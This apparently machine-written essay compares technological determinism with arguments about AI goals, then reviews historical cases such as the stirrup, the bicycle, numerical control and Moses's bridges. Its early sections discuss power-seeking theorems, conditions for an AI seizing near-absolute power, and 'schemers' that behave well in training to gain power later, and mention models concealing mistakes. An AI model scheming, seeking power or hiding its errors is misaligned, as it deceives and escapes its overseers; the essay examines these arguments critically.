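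The most damaging objection is that rearranged goals may have little to do with any real agent. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values of the two options would make robbery the better choice, and blackmail, murder and other crimes could be added to the options. None of this makes decent people more likely to commit a crime, because they did not acquire their values by chance. Similarly, most rearrangements of an agent's values might make it resist shutdown, but that doesn't show that training could easily have produced one of them. The objection applies to any theorem that counts goals without modelling how an agent acquires them.

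Thorstad is less convincing about why training should turn out well. One example uses a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused and gave good moral reasons. The answer shows that the model is capable of recognising what people would want, but it is only weak evidence of the model's propensity to act that way when it has something to gain by doing otherwise. Bostrom's pi-calculating agent could give the same answer if that helped it to survive.

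### What random goals would imply

Some philosophers assume for the sake of argument that an AI agent's goals would be random, and ask what would follow. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who assigns an independent random value to each way the world might turn out. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth.

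If Sia makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. Gallow finds that in more complicated decisions Sia leans toward actions with more predictable results, keeping its present desires, and choices that leave it more choices later. Gallow illustrates the last tendency with a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With four prizes in all, as in the worked example, Sia waits on the first day 75% of the time.

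Gallow doubts that these biases support a prediction of catastrophe. Removing humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents tend to force it to make them. A bias toward having choices also differs from a bias toward survival. If Sia can play Russian roulette or take a safe way out, and gets the same offer again each time it survives, it will tend to play the first round, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow also points out that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom choose either.

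The roulette example relies on the same kind of counting that Dreamland calls into question. Sia plays because it gives separate random values to leaving safely after one round, after two rounds, and so on. An agent that treated these as the same outcome would have no reason to play unless it preferred death. Gallow has responded to criticism of the random values by asking which probability distribution the critics would use instead. Neither side could easily answer, since nobody has a well-supported distribution over the goals of future AI systems.

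Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, like Omohundro's, and is not indifferent between all outcomes. The only other assumptions are that any assignment of values to outcomes is possible and that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. The agent's values need not be independent of one another.

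Tarsney measures an agent's power in a situation by the range of results it can bring about, including results that depend partly on chance. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If that situation expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will make some sacrifice or take some risk to get there. Staying alive usually has this advantage over being destroyed, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get much the same result. Free information never reduces an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it, and money, energy and computing power help with nearly everything.

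Real options are seldom so easy to compare, because most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with nine outcomes and hates the tenth will prefer the first situation, where it can rule out the tenth. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Which situation is more attractive therefore depends on the agent's goals, but the thesis was supposed to hold whatever those goals are.

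Tarsney finds the thesis most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Whatever the agent's goal, no other situation is better. But the agent still has to weigh the risk of failure. If it values its best outcome at 1, failure at 0 and its present prospects at 0.6, it will gamble on absolute power only when it puts its chance of success above 60%. If its present prospects were worth 0.95, that chance would have to be above 95%.

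In a world with many strong rivals, like the present one, nobody can hope for absolute power, and trying for it is dangerous. The thesis therefore predicts much less in such a world, and the danger from power-seeking is greater if one AI system gets far ahead than if several companies and countries stay roughly level. This agrees with Bostrom's own exceptions. But where one system might get far ahead, the tendency to seek power wouldn't need to be strong to matter. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

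An agent can gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so a full argument that AI would cause catastrophe also has to show that an AI system's goals would conflict with people's.

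Other philosophers question particular steps in Bostrom's reasoning. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow considered goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

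### Counting what training could produce

In a later report, from 2023, Carlsmith applied counting to training. He considered schemers, his term for AI systems that behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power afterwards. A model that does its tasks for their own sake must have fairly specific goals to score well, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well stops its developers from changing it. On this reasoning, many more possible schemers than honest models would score well. If training were equally likely to produce any high-scoring model, it would probably produce a schemer.

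Carlsmith gave more weight to a looser version of the argument, which holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so scheming deserves serious attention unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He did not rely on the strict version, because training may well favour some models over others. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train advanced AI systems that pursue goals and understand their own situation.

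In 2024 the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that similar counting would lead to an obviously false conclusion. A large neural network can fit its training examples in an enormous number of ways, and nearly all of them would produce nonsense on new examples, so by counting we would expect networks only to memorise their examples. But networks generally do well on new examples, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting arguments provide no evidence that training will produce schemers.

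Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted possible behaviours when they should have counted the settings of a network's adjustable values, or the programs that these settings carry out. Many different settings produce the same simple behaviour, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks learn general patterns. A counting argument could still show that scheming is likely if scheming turned out to be a simple way of scoring well.

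Hubinger's reply successfully defends the method, but the method is still hard to use because nobody knows how to count the settings that amount to scheming. Belrose and Pope's objection doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Training makes some outcomes much more likely than others, and scheming might be one of the likely ones. To find out, researchers have to train models in different ways and compare the results.

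### Learning norms from human writing

Bostrom also considered ways of predicting a superintelligent system's aims that do not rely on instrumental convergence. One was to ask whether the system had inherited its aims from a human, as a digital copy of a human brain might. Language models are not brain copies, but they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. This is the basis of the opposite claim about defaults, that such models will tend to have broadly human norms unless something interferes.

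Salib and Goldstein (2025) say in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that the classic argument treats an AI system's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. But a system that becomes intelligent by imitating people is not a random draw, and they expect its goals, like its reasoning, to resemble those of the people it imitates.

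Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* explains how a model might acquire norms in this way. To predict how a conversation will continue, a model has to learn that an accusation calls for a response, that a promise binds the person who makes it, and that someone who offers an excuse is admitting to having broken a standard. On this view, a model absorbs a rough sense of help, harm and fairness as it learns language, and post-training mainly selects from what is already there. The essay therefore predicts partial alignment by default, with some further improvement as models learn more from their text. It also says that the view would be undermined if developers found it just as easy to align a system that had learned from nothing human.

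A model that can predict how people follow a norm does not necessarily follow the norm itself. As Cosmos Institute concedes, an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well is not necessarily a saint. Before post-training, a language model will continue a villain's speech when that fits the text. Cosmos Institute replies that learning from people gives post-training something good to select. This is a sound reason to expect a language model to be easier to align than a system that starts with no knowledge of people. But the outcome then depends on what post-training selects, and therefore on what developers reward.

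Models also inherit the worse parts of human behaviour. Cosmos Institute accepts that models bluff, cut corners and conceal mistakes, and compares them to employees under pressure. The comparison is less reassuring than the essay suggests, because people also seek power, and some who had the chance to rule without limits have taken it. A model with broadly human norms might work honestly in an office but still behave badly if it could gain near-absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive. Salib and Goldstein add that even well-behaved AI systems could come into conflict with people over scarce resources, as people do with each other.

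The argument from imitation also applies less to newer training methods. Salib and Goldstein point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, begin as imitators but are then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to hard problems. This second stage resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people often found alien. They suggest that such training could move models back toward the less human behaviour that the classic argument predicted. If so, the default tendencies a model has after pretraining may not persist in the product a company sells.

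### What argument alone can establish

Argument can establish conditional claims. For example, an agent will probably seek nearly absolute power if it reliably pursues goals in the outside world, has a good chance of gaining that power, would gain enough from it to justify the risk, and has no strong objection to what it would have to do to people. This helps developers see which combinations of conditions to avoid. It also answers Kateb's suspicion that people who fear machines must be imagining them with a will of their own, because the agent in the argument needs goals and an opportunity, but no hatred of people or love of control.

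Argument alone cannot show how often training will produce a power-seeking agent. The theorems concern the range of possible goals, which is only one sense of "by default", and do not show which goals current methods produce. For example, the theorem of Turner and colleagues covers most rearrangements of a reward function, but it does not show whether a company's training of a particular model will produce one of them. Ellul's theory had a similar gap, because it covered technique as a whole but no particular technique.

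The case for alignment by default has the same limitation. It gives a reason to expect human norms in a language model, but doesn't show how strong those norms are or how much reinforcement learning they would survive. Heilbroner had no empirical studies to draw on, but AI researchers can test and retrain the systems they are arguing about. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried to test instrumental convergence on existing models. Gallow also ends by calling for empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want and whether they will have desires at all.

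## Histories of single technologies

Historians can test some general claims about technology, and Marx's remark about mills is a simple example. MacKenzie (1984), in *Marx and the Machine*, says the remark has few rivals as a summary of technological determinism, but doubts its accuracy. Research by the historian Marc Bloch suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills in favour of a central water-mill, where they could more easily collect dues from peasants. On this evidence, the lords did not owe their power to the hand-mill.

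Both sides of the older debate relied heavily on case studies of single technologies. The stirrup became a standard example of a small device that transformed a society. Writers who favoured social shaping cited the bicycle and the automatic machine tool. Winner used road bridges near New York to argue that a designer can build a political aim into a physical structure. Critics have since challenged all four cases, with different results.

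### The stirrup and feudalism

In 1962 the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup had led to feudalism, in which medieval lords granted land in return for military service. He built on the work of the German historian Heinrich Brunner. According to *The great stirrup controversy* (Gans, 2002), Brunner proposed in 1887 that feudalism was a side effect of mounted shock combat among the Franks. In this way of fighting, a horseman charges with his lance held firmly under one arm, so that the horse's weight drives the point.

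White thought that the stirrup made such a charge possible. A rider without stirrups has to strike with the strength of his arm. With them, White wrote in a passage reproduced by Tedium (2022), the hand "merely guided" the blow. The new cavalry needed expensive warhorses, armour and training. In the first half of the eighth century, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who would serve him on horseback. In White's account, these grants grew into the feudal order.

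Brunner had explained Martel's reforms by the threat from Muslim armies. According to a student essay published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2016), White doubted that this threat was enough to make a ruler reorganise a whole society and risk losing the Church's support. He used archaeological finds to date the stirrup's arrival in western Europe to Martel's time, and concluded that it was the missing cause. The argument depends on that date, because the stirrup can't have prompted Martel's reforms if it became common only a century later.

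The historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked White's book in 1963. *The Great Stirrup Controversy* reports that Sawyer accused White of "technical determinism". The charge was partly unfair. White knew that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and still fought on foot, so he did not think the device compelled anyone to use it in a particular way. He thought this choice hurt them at Hastings in 1066, where Norman cavalry helped to defeat them. That explanation, like Dafoe's, relies on competition between societies rather than on any power in the stirrup itself.

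White's evidence was the bigger problem. Gans says the historian Bernard Bachrach successfully attacked many of White's and Brunner's basic points in 1970, and concludes that the stirrup was convenient for shock combat but not necessary. The Avars and the Byzantines also rode with stirrups before Martel was born, and neither developed feudalism of the Frankish kind. Sloan similarly objects that White had to explain why the stirrup should be linked so closely to Martel's dynasty. White himself pointed out that an earlier claim about stirrups had failed. Many people once credited them for the Gothic victory over a Roman army at Adrianople in 378, until historians established that the Goths had none.

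Historians now generally reject the thesis that the stirrup led to feudalism, and many doubt that there was ever a single feudal system for one cause to explain. Their objections refute only this particular chain of causes, so a determinist could accept them and look for a better example, such as the cannon.

### Rival bicycles

Pinch and Bijker used the bicycle to illustrate interpretive flexibility. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s had pedals fixed to a very large front wheel, and the rider sat almost directly above it. Athletic young men valued its speed and the nerve it required. Many women and older men saw it as a machine that could throw them over the handlebars. Makers offered tricycles, smaller wheels and other designs to people who wanted something safer. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that the different designs coexisted and had an equal claim to the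 name "bicycle". Pinch and Bijker wanted to know how people came to see one of them as *the* bicycle and abandoned the rest.

Part of Pinch and Bijker's answer concerns the air-filled tyre. John Boyd Dunlop, who promoted it, thought it was the best solution to vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of course notes, few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and difficult to engineer, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration. It won over the groups that mattered when it proved to be faster. The dispute ended, but the tyre had succeeded as a way to go faster rather than as a way to reduce vibration. Pinch and Bijker called this closure by redefining the problem. They distinguished it from rhetorical closure, in which somebody simply announces that a problem no longer exists, for example by advertising a bicycle as safe.

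A determinist can accept that different groups wanted different machines for a while and still argue that the disagreement ended for mechanical reasons. On a high-wheeler, one turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a wheel 54 inches across carried the rider about 14 feet. A chain that turns a 27-inch wheel twice for each turn of the pedals takes the rider just as far, but much closer to the ground. Once makers could produce a reliable chain, the large wheel lost its main advantage. Air tyres were also faster, regardless of what anyone thought of them.

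Pinch and Bijker could answer that speed settled the matter only because racing cyclists had influence. If most buyers had wanted a cheap, puncture-proof machine, solid tyres might have stayed in use longer. This is plausible, but the history of one machine in one market can't show whether it is true.

In a 2002 article in the journal *Technology and Culture*, the cycling historian Nick Clayton disputed the facts behind Pinch and Bijker's account, and they published a reply defending their approach. Their claim that different riders wanted different things from a bicycle could still hold even if several dates were wrong. But their claim about redefining the problem is more vulnerable to factual errors, because it depends on who adopted the air tyre, in what order, and why. If ordinary riders had already made the tyre a success because it was comfortable, the episode would no longer illustrate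 the idea. The bicycle is therefore better evidence that a design can stay unsettled for years than it is of how a design becomes settled.

*The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) argues that the method concentrates on the choices of groups and has contributed little to understanding how social structures influence technology. A study of the groups that argued over bicycles can easily miss people who had no influence on the design because they were too poor to buy one. In 1995, Bijker had responded to earlier criticism of this kind with the concept of a technological frame, as *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* recounts. A frame is roughly the set of goals, theories and habits that guide how a group thinks about an artifact.

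### Who chose numerical control?

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. Traditionally, a skilled machinist guided it with cranks, levers and handles. In *Social choice in machine design*, Noble (1979) asked why American industry automated this work in one way when another was available.

General Electric and a few other firms developed a method called record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, conceived the rival method, numerical control. Programmers described the part mathematically, worked out a path for the cutting tool, and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. They could therefore prepare the tape in an office, without a machinist making the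 first part.

Noble's best-documented explanation for the success of numerical control is government money. Parsons sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949 and contracted out most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money in the technology. In 1955 its promoters persuaded the Air Force to require numerical control in the specifications for its stockpile of machine tools. The Air Force then paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. It spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

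That money also affected the design, because builders competed to meet the Air Force's performance requirements and had no incentive to make a cheaper machine for ordinary firms. The Air Force also promoted APT, a programming language from MIT that could control a tool along five axes. Many aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, and their staff resisted APT, which was unreliable and needed a bigger computer and more skilled programmers. Senior managers overruled them, partly because Air Force contracts covered the plants' costs. Noble argues that making APT the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

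Noble's more famous explanation is that managers wanted control over their workers. Record-playback depended on the machinist's skill, and numerical control gave managers a way around it. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed factories in the late 1960s and observed planning and control moving from the shop floor to the office. Management in the large metalworking firms had overseen the technology's development, and Noble doubted that this shift was a coincidence. Penguin Random House's description of *Forces of Production*, Noble's later book on the subject, lists the wish for control "among other reasons" why equally promising methods lost.

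Recording may have been less promising than numerical control, because a recording can only repeat what a machinist has already managed to do, and few people could guide a tool along five axes at once by hand. Parsons wanted to cut the difficult curves of rotor-blade templates so accurately that he used a computer to calculate where to drill. According to a reference article from EBSCO, numerical control became the standard because it met the technical challenge of automating general-purpose tools and also gave managers more control.

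This objection is strong for aircraft wings but weaker for simple brackets. Most metalworking firms did not need five axes, and Noble's complaint is partly that they ended up with machinery designed for customers who did. But to show that industry chose badly, he would also need evidence that record-playback would have served the smaller firms well, and companies dropped it too soon for anyone to find out. The two explanations also compete. If the Air Force's money was enough to decide the outcome, managers' desire for control over their workers may not have affected it.

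The effects on workers are also disputed. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, argued that numerical control suited small workshops making between 50 and 2,000 copies of a part. He said that such shops had about 90% of the machines, and that he had never seen a switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of all machine tools and 60% of the numerically controlled ones. This contradicts Kuttner's figure, but it also means that numerical control was by then no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. Fallows called Noble's history of the machines masterful, but found the implication that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills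 much less persuasive.

Noble had found that managers still needed skilled machinists. MacKenzie quotes one who explained to Noble that drills wander, cutters wear down, and metal springs back when released from a clamp. Noble therefore argued that social relations shape a technology twice, once when people design it and again when workers and managers struggle over its use. A later economic study, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, fits the second part of this argument. It found that industries more exposed to computerised tools cut production jobs between 1970 and 2010, but that union members were shielded from the losses.

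Noble's case has held up better than White's. The record of what the Air Force paid for is detailed and hard to explain away. Noble's claim about managers' motives is plausible but less certain, and his claim that a better alternative lost out is unproved.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) describes some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, near New York. Robert Moses, the official who built them, supposedly made them too low for buses to use his parkways (landscaped roads for leisure driving). People with cars could drive to Jones Beach, a state park Moses had created, but poorer New Yorkers, many of them Black, relied on buses. If the story is true, Moses acted out of prejudice, and without any further action from him, the overpasses continued to make the beach harder for these people to reach.

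Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced Caro's evidence to two conversations. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and said that Moses told him to build the bridges low. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who recalled measuring one bridge at 11 feet high at the kerb. Koppelman inferred Moses's motive from the height, so Shapiro is the only witness to the order.

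Joerges argued that the bridges had little to do with keeping buses out. American parkways generally excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, a practice that went back to nineteenth-century carriage roads, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. Civil engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive and served no purpose.

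In the same journal issue, the sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper printed a timetable for buses to Jones Beach. Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, quotes their remark that they had considered publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable refutes the popular version, in which nobody could reach the beach without a car, but not Caro's account. He had written that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous" (quoted in NYC Urbanism, *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*).

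The ban on buses is a more serious difficulty, because low bridges were not needed to keep buses out if the law already did. In an interview discussed in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever* (2022), Caro recalled Shapiro saying that Moses's side had legislation passed to keep buses off the parkways. Joerges thought such bans were normal and needed no special explanation. Moses could still have had a reason to want both, since a later government could easily repeal the law but would have to rebuild 200 bridges to let buses through.

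In 2017 the planning historian Thomas Campanella, who had long doubted the story, compared bridge heights. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a Washington Post article, reports that he recorded the clearances of the 20 original bridges, viaducts and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway and of 20 on other parkways of the period, and that the Southern State ones were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism gives their average eastbound clearance as 107.6 inches, just under 9 feet, and says that four were under 8 feet. Campanella concluded that Shapiro was right.

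These measurements count against Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner, but they don't show why he built lower. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, told the Post that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had given cost as the reason.

The historian Peter Shulman questioned whether the difference in bridge height would have mattered to a bus. *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2024), a reposted copy of the Post's article, quotes his estimate that buses today are about 118 inches high. The greatest height Campanella cited was 123.2 inches, for the Saw Mill River Parkway. A modern bus would have only about 5 inches of clearance there, too little to be safe, so the older parkways may have been no more usable for buses than Moses's. But Shulman did not know how tall buses were in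 the 1920s. If they were around 9 feet, many could have passed under the Saw Mill bridges but none under the lowest four on the Southern State. Koppelman's figure of 11 feet at the kerb doesn't support Caro's claim, because a bridge that high would clear a modern bus by more than a foot.

Moses also had more direct ways of keeping people out. He vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Caro reported that Black groups found it hard to get permits for their chartered buses. In 1951 Moses wrote that the one-way fare of 80 cents kept many low-income families away. Even if Shapiro told the truth about the bridges, they may have added little to the effect of fares and permits. The Post concluded that the question "cannot be easily resolved", and that is still true. Campanella established that the bridges were unusually low, but the evidence for the motive is one man's recollection, and nobody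 has measured how many people the bridges kept away.

### How stories outlive their critics

Joerges found that the story changed as scholars retold it. One German article called Moses an architect, described the parkways as the only way to reach the beaches, and credited Winner with noticing that the bridges were low. Woolgar and Cooper compared the story to an urban legend that would keep spreading whatever its critics wrote. Joerges disagreed in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) and predicted that scholars would cite the story less.

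Woolgar and Cooper have turned out to be closer to the truth. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) retells the story and cites Woolgar and Cooper's critical article in support of it. In 2021 the American transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, used the story at the White House, and History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* reports that urbanists largely applauded his remarks. A university text from 2023, *Langdon Winner. 'Do Artifacts Have Politics?'*, presents it as fact. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to the bridges before applying the same kind of analysis to social media algorithms. Not all of these uses are mistaken, since Campanella's measurements gave the story new support and a philosopher can use a disputed example to explain an idea. But several of these writers don't mention that the story is disputed.

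The history of the stirrup has been told in a similar way. In a radio script, Lienhard, of the University of Houston, says that the wide use of stirrups began "right in AD 732" and that feudalism "rode in on this little invention".

Joerges thought the bridges were so popular because they offered a whole theory of technology in a few lines, with a moral and a real place as an example. In the mailing-list discussion that Berry joined, the historian James Sumner observed that Winner's article has only three paragraphs on the bridges, yet class discussions always turn to them. Sumner considered Winner's argument about nuclear power stronger, and suspected that students like the bridges because a racist bridge sounds contentious. He added that many scholars have since noticed so many other examples that they would stay convinced even if someone disproved this one.

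That may be reasonable, but if disproving the story would change nobody's mind about the theory, the story illustrated the theory and was not evidence for it. Winner seems to have seen it that way, since he told Joerges that he was interested in moral issues and political choices, not in explanation.

Joerges also mentions the popular story that Japan gave up firearms and went back to the sword, which Noel Perrin told in a 1979 book. According to Joerges, the historian Conrad Totman reviewed the book and found that the Japanese had neither intended to do this nor done it. The story appeals to people who think a society can renounce a powerful weapon, because it seems to contradict the theory that competition forces every society to adopt one.

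### What one history can establish

Case studies are good at showing that people had options and who chose between them. MacKenzie recommends looking for points at which "things could have been different", and Noble found several. In 1955, for example, the Air Force changed a specification, and machine-tool builders then changed what they developed. A determinist who believes the technology would have taken the same form whoever the customer was has to explain that sequence. General theories can rarely be tested against such specific events.

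It is much harder to show that the alternative would have lasted. If the Air Force had never paid for numerical control and industry had adopted record-playback in the 1950s, computers would still have become cheaper, and manufacturers might have switched to programmed machines by the 1970s or 1980s anyway. The Air Force's decision would then have changed who benefited for twenty years, but not which technology manufacturers ended up using. Noble's documents are compatible with that history and with one in which machinists kept control permanently. People who argue over whether the typewriter keyboard is a case of path dependence face the same problem.

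Historians also choose their cases, usually because something interesting happened. Suppose 100 technologies came into use over some period and only ten of them had a serious rival. If historians looking for lost alternatives studied those ten, readers would get the impression that there is always an alternative, even if every study were accurate. A determinist who collected only examples of smooth progress would mislead readers in the other direction. The historian Thomas Misa found that the scale of a study also matters, because choices that are obvious in one workshop over five years can disappear from a history of several centuries. Similarly, a striking anecdote about one AI model shows that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

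Evidence of what a technology's designers or buyers intended doesn't show what they achieved. The nineteenth-century writer Andrew Ure said that the self-acting mule, an automatic machine for spinning cotton, would restore order among the workers. Marx quoted him, treating good evidence of what employers hoped for as evidence of what such machines did. MacKenzie reports later research by the historian William Lazonick, who found that the male spinners of Lancashire kept their positions on the new machines, built a strong union and protected their wages.

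Lazonick also compared Lancashire with New England. Mill owners in Lancashire preferred mules, while those in New England preferred ring spinning frames, although both machines were available in both places. Lazonick attributed the difference partly to wages and other costs, and partly to how relations between employers and workers had developed in each region. The comparison is better evidence of social shaping than either region alone, because each region shows what the other might have done. But it doesn't show that both choices could have lasted, since the two regions made similar goods and one might eventually have driven the other out of business.

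## Repeated inventions and similar AI models

Lancashire and New England are only two cases, and a similarity or difference between two cases can easily be an accident. Accident is a much less likely explanation when the same thing happens many times in places that have no contact. Determinists have long applied this reasoning to inventions that several people made independently. People who compare AI models now apply it to behaviour. If models from five companies all act the same way, one company's choice is probably not the cause. The reasoning works only if the cases are independent and someone has counted the failures as well as the successes.

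### The list of 148 inventions

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. For example, Newton and Leibniz both worked out calculus, four astronomers observed sunspots in 1611, and Adams and Le Verrier each calculated where to look for Neptune. Ogburn argued that an invention depends heavily on a culture's accumulated knowledge and tools, not only on the inventor's ability. He thought that once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was very likely to combine them. He was less sure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once. He also admitted that nobody could describe the conditions fully enough to explain why the aeroplane was not invented ten years earlier.

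Barnett and colleagues use the same kind of evidence to argue that technologies arrive in a fixed order. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for making aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have happened only once (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Once a discovery is public, other people have little reason to keep looking for it, so several people may have been close to making a discovery that is credited to one. Merton's evidence included the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries independently. Such cases show what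 happens when a discovery does not end the search. No such evidence exists for most discoveries, and a defender of Merton's claim can always say that somebody else would have made them.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of the pairs on the list were not the same invention. The steamboat entry names five men, but "steamboat" covers vessels with different engines and hulls, and only some of these vessels made money. Other entries are doubtful because the inventors were not independent. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes's work. It also includes Galileo among the claimants to the telescope, but he built his after hearing about a Dutch one. Ogburn and Thomas acknowledged some of these difficulties and put question marks beside the claims they doubted.

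Schmookler's objection limits what the list can support, because the more loosely someone describes an invention, the more often it will seem to recur. There is good evidence that somebody would have put a steam engine in a boat, but it does not show that somebody would have built the particular boat that succeeded.

### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that a large number of multiple inventions could arise by chance. He imagined blindfolded people reaching for apples on a tree. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inventions and 1,000 attempts, and each attempt is equally likely to hit any of them. A given invention escapes a single attempt with probability 0.999, so it escapes all 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. More generally, if there are on average *m* attempts for each possible invention, the probability that people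 make a given one exactly *k* times is close to

*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The results for 1,000 possible inventions depend heavily on how many attempts people make:

| Attempts | Never made | Made once | Made more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 951 | 48 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 264 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 149 | 801 |

Repeated invention doesn't prove that any particular invention was inevitable. A historian looking back on the world with 1,000 attempts would find 632 inventions, of which people had made 264, or over 40%, more than once. The historian would find no record of the 368 possible inventions that people missed. With 3,000 attempts, people miss only about 5% of possible inventions, so heavy effort does make an invention likely, even when nobody knows where to look.

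In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) accepted that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, and that nobody had identified those conditions well. Historians usually know who solved a problem but not how many others worked on it and failed. He warned that a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" if a funding body paid for only one or two projects on each problem to avoid duplication.

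This also affects how to read Barnett and colleagues' example from AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short delay fits their view that technologies appear soon after they become possible. But wealthy companies were also trying hard to build such models, which would explain the delay equally well. A list of short delays would leave out any technology that was possible but that nobody was trying to build.

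Real inventors can see which problems look important, and many work on the same ones. Famous coincidences show that duplication happens but not how often, so the economist Clancy looked for broader measurements in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of this happening over a whole project was about 2.5%. In a study of researchers who map protein structures, more than one independent team worked on 2.9% of the proteins. In American patent records, disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful applications.

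These rates are far too low for Merton's claim to hold for ordinary research. In Price's model, duplicates make up 2.5% of discoveries when there is about one attempt for every 20 possible discoveries, as in the first row of the table. People would then miss about 95% of the possible discoveries.

But Clancy also found that important discoveries attract far more people. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. This makes a large difference over time. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%.

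Price's model is consistent with both findings. Suppose there are ten major ideas that attract five attempts each on average, and 10,000 minor ones that attract only 0.05. People would probably make all ten major discoveries, nine or ten of them more than once. They would make about 490 of the minor ones and miss more than 9,500. Only about 4% of all discoveries would be duplicates, but almost all the famous ones would be. So Ogburn and Thomas could have been right about major inventions even though most small ones are not repeated.

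### Societies that developed apart
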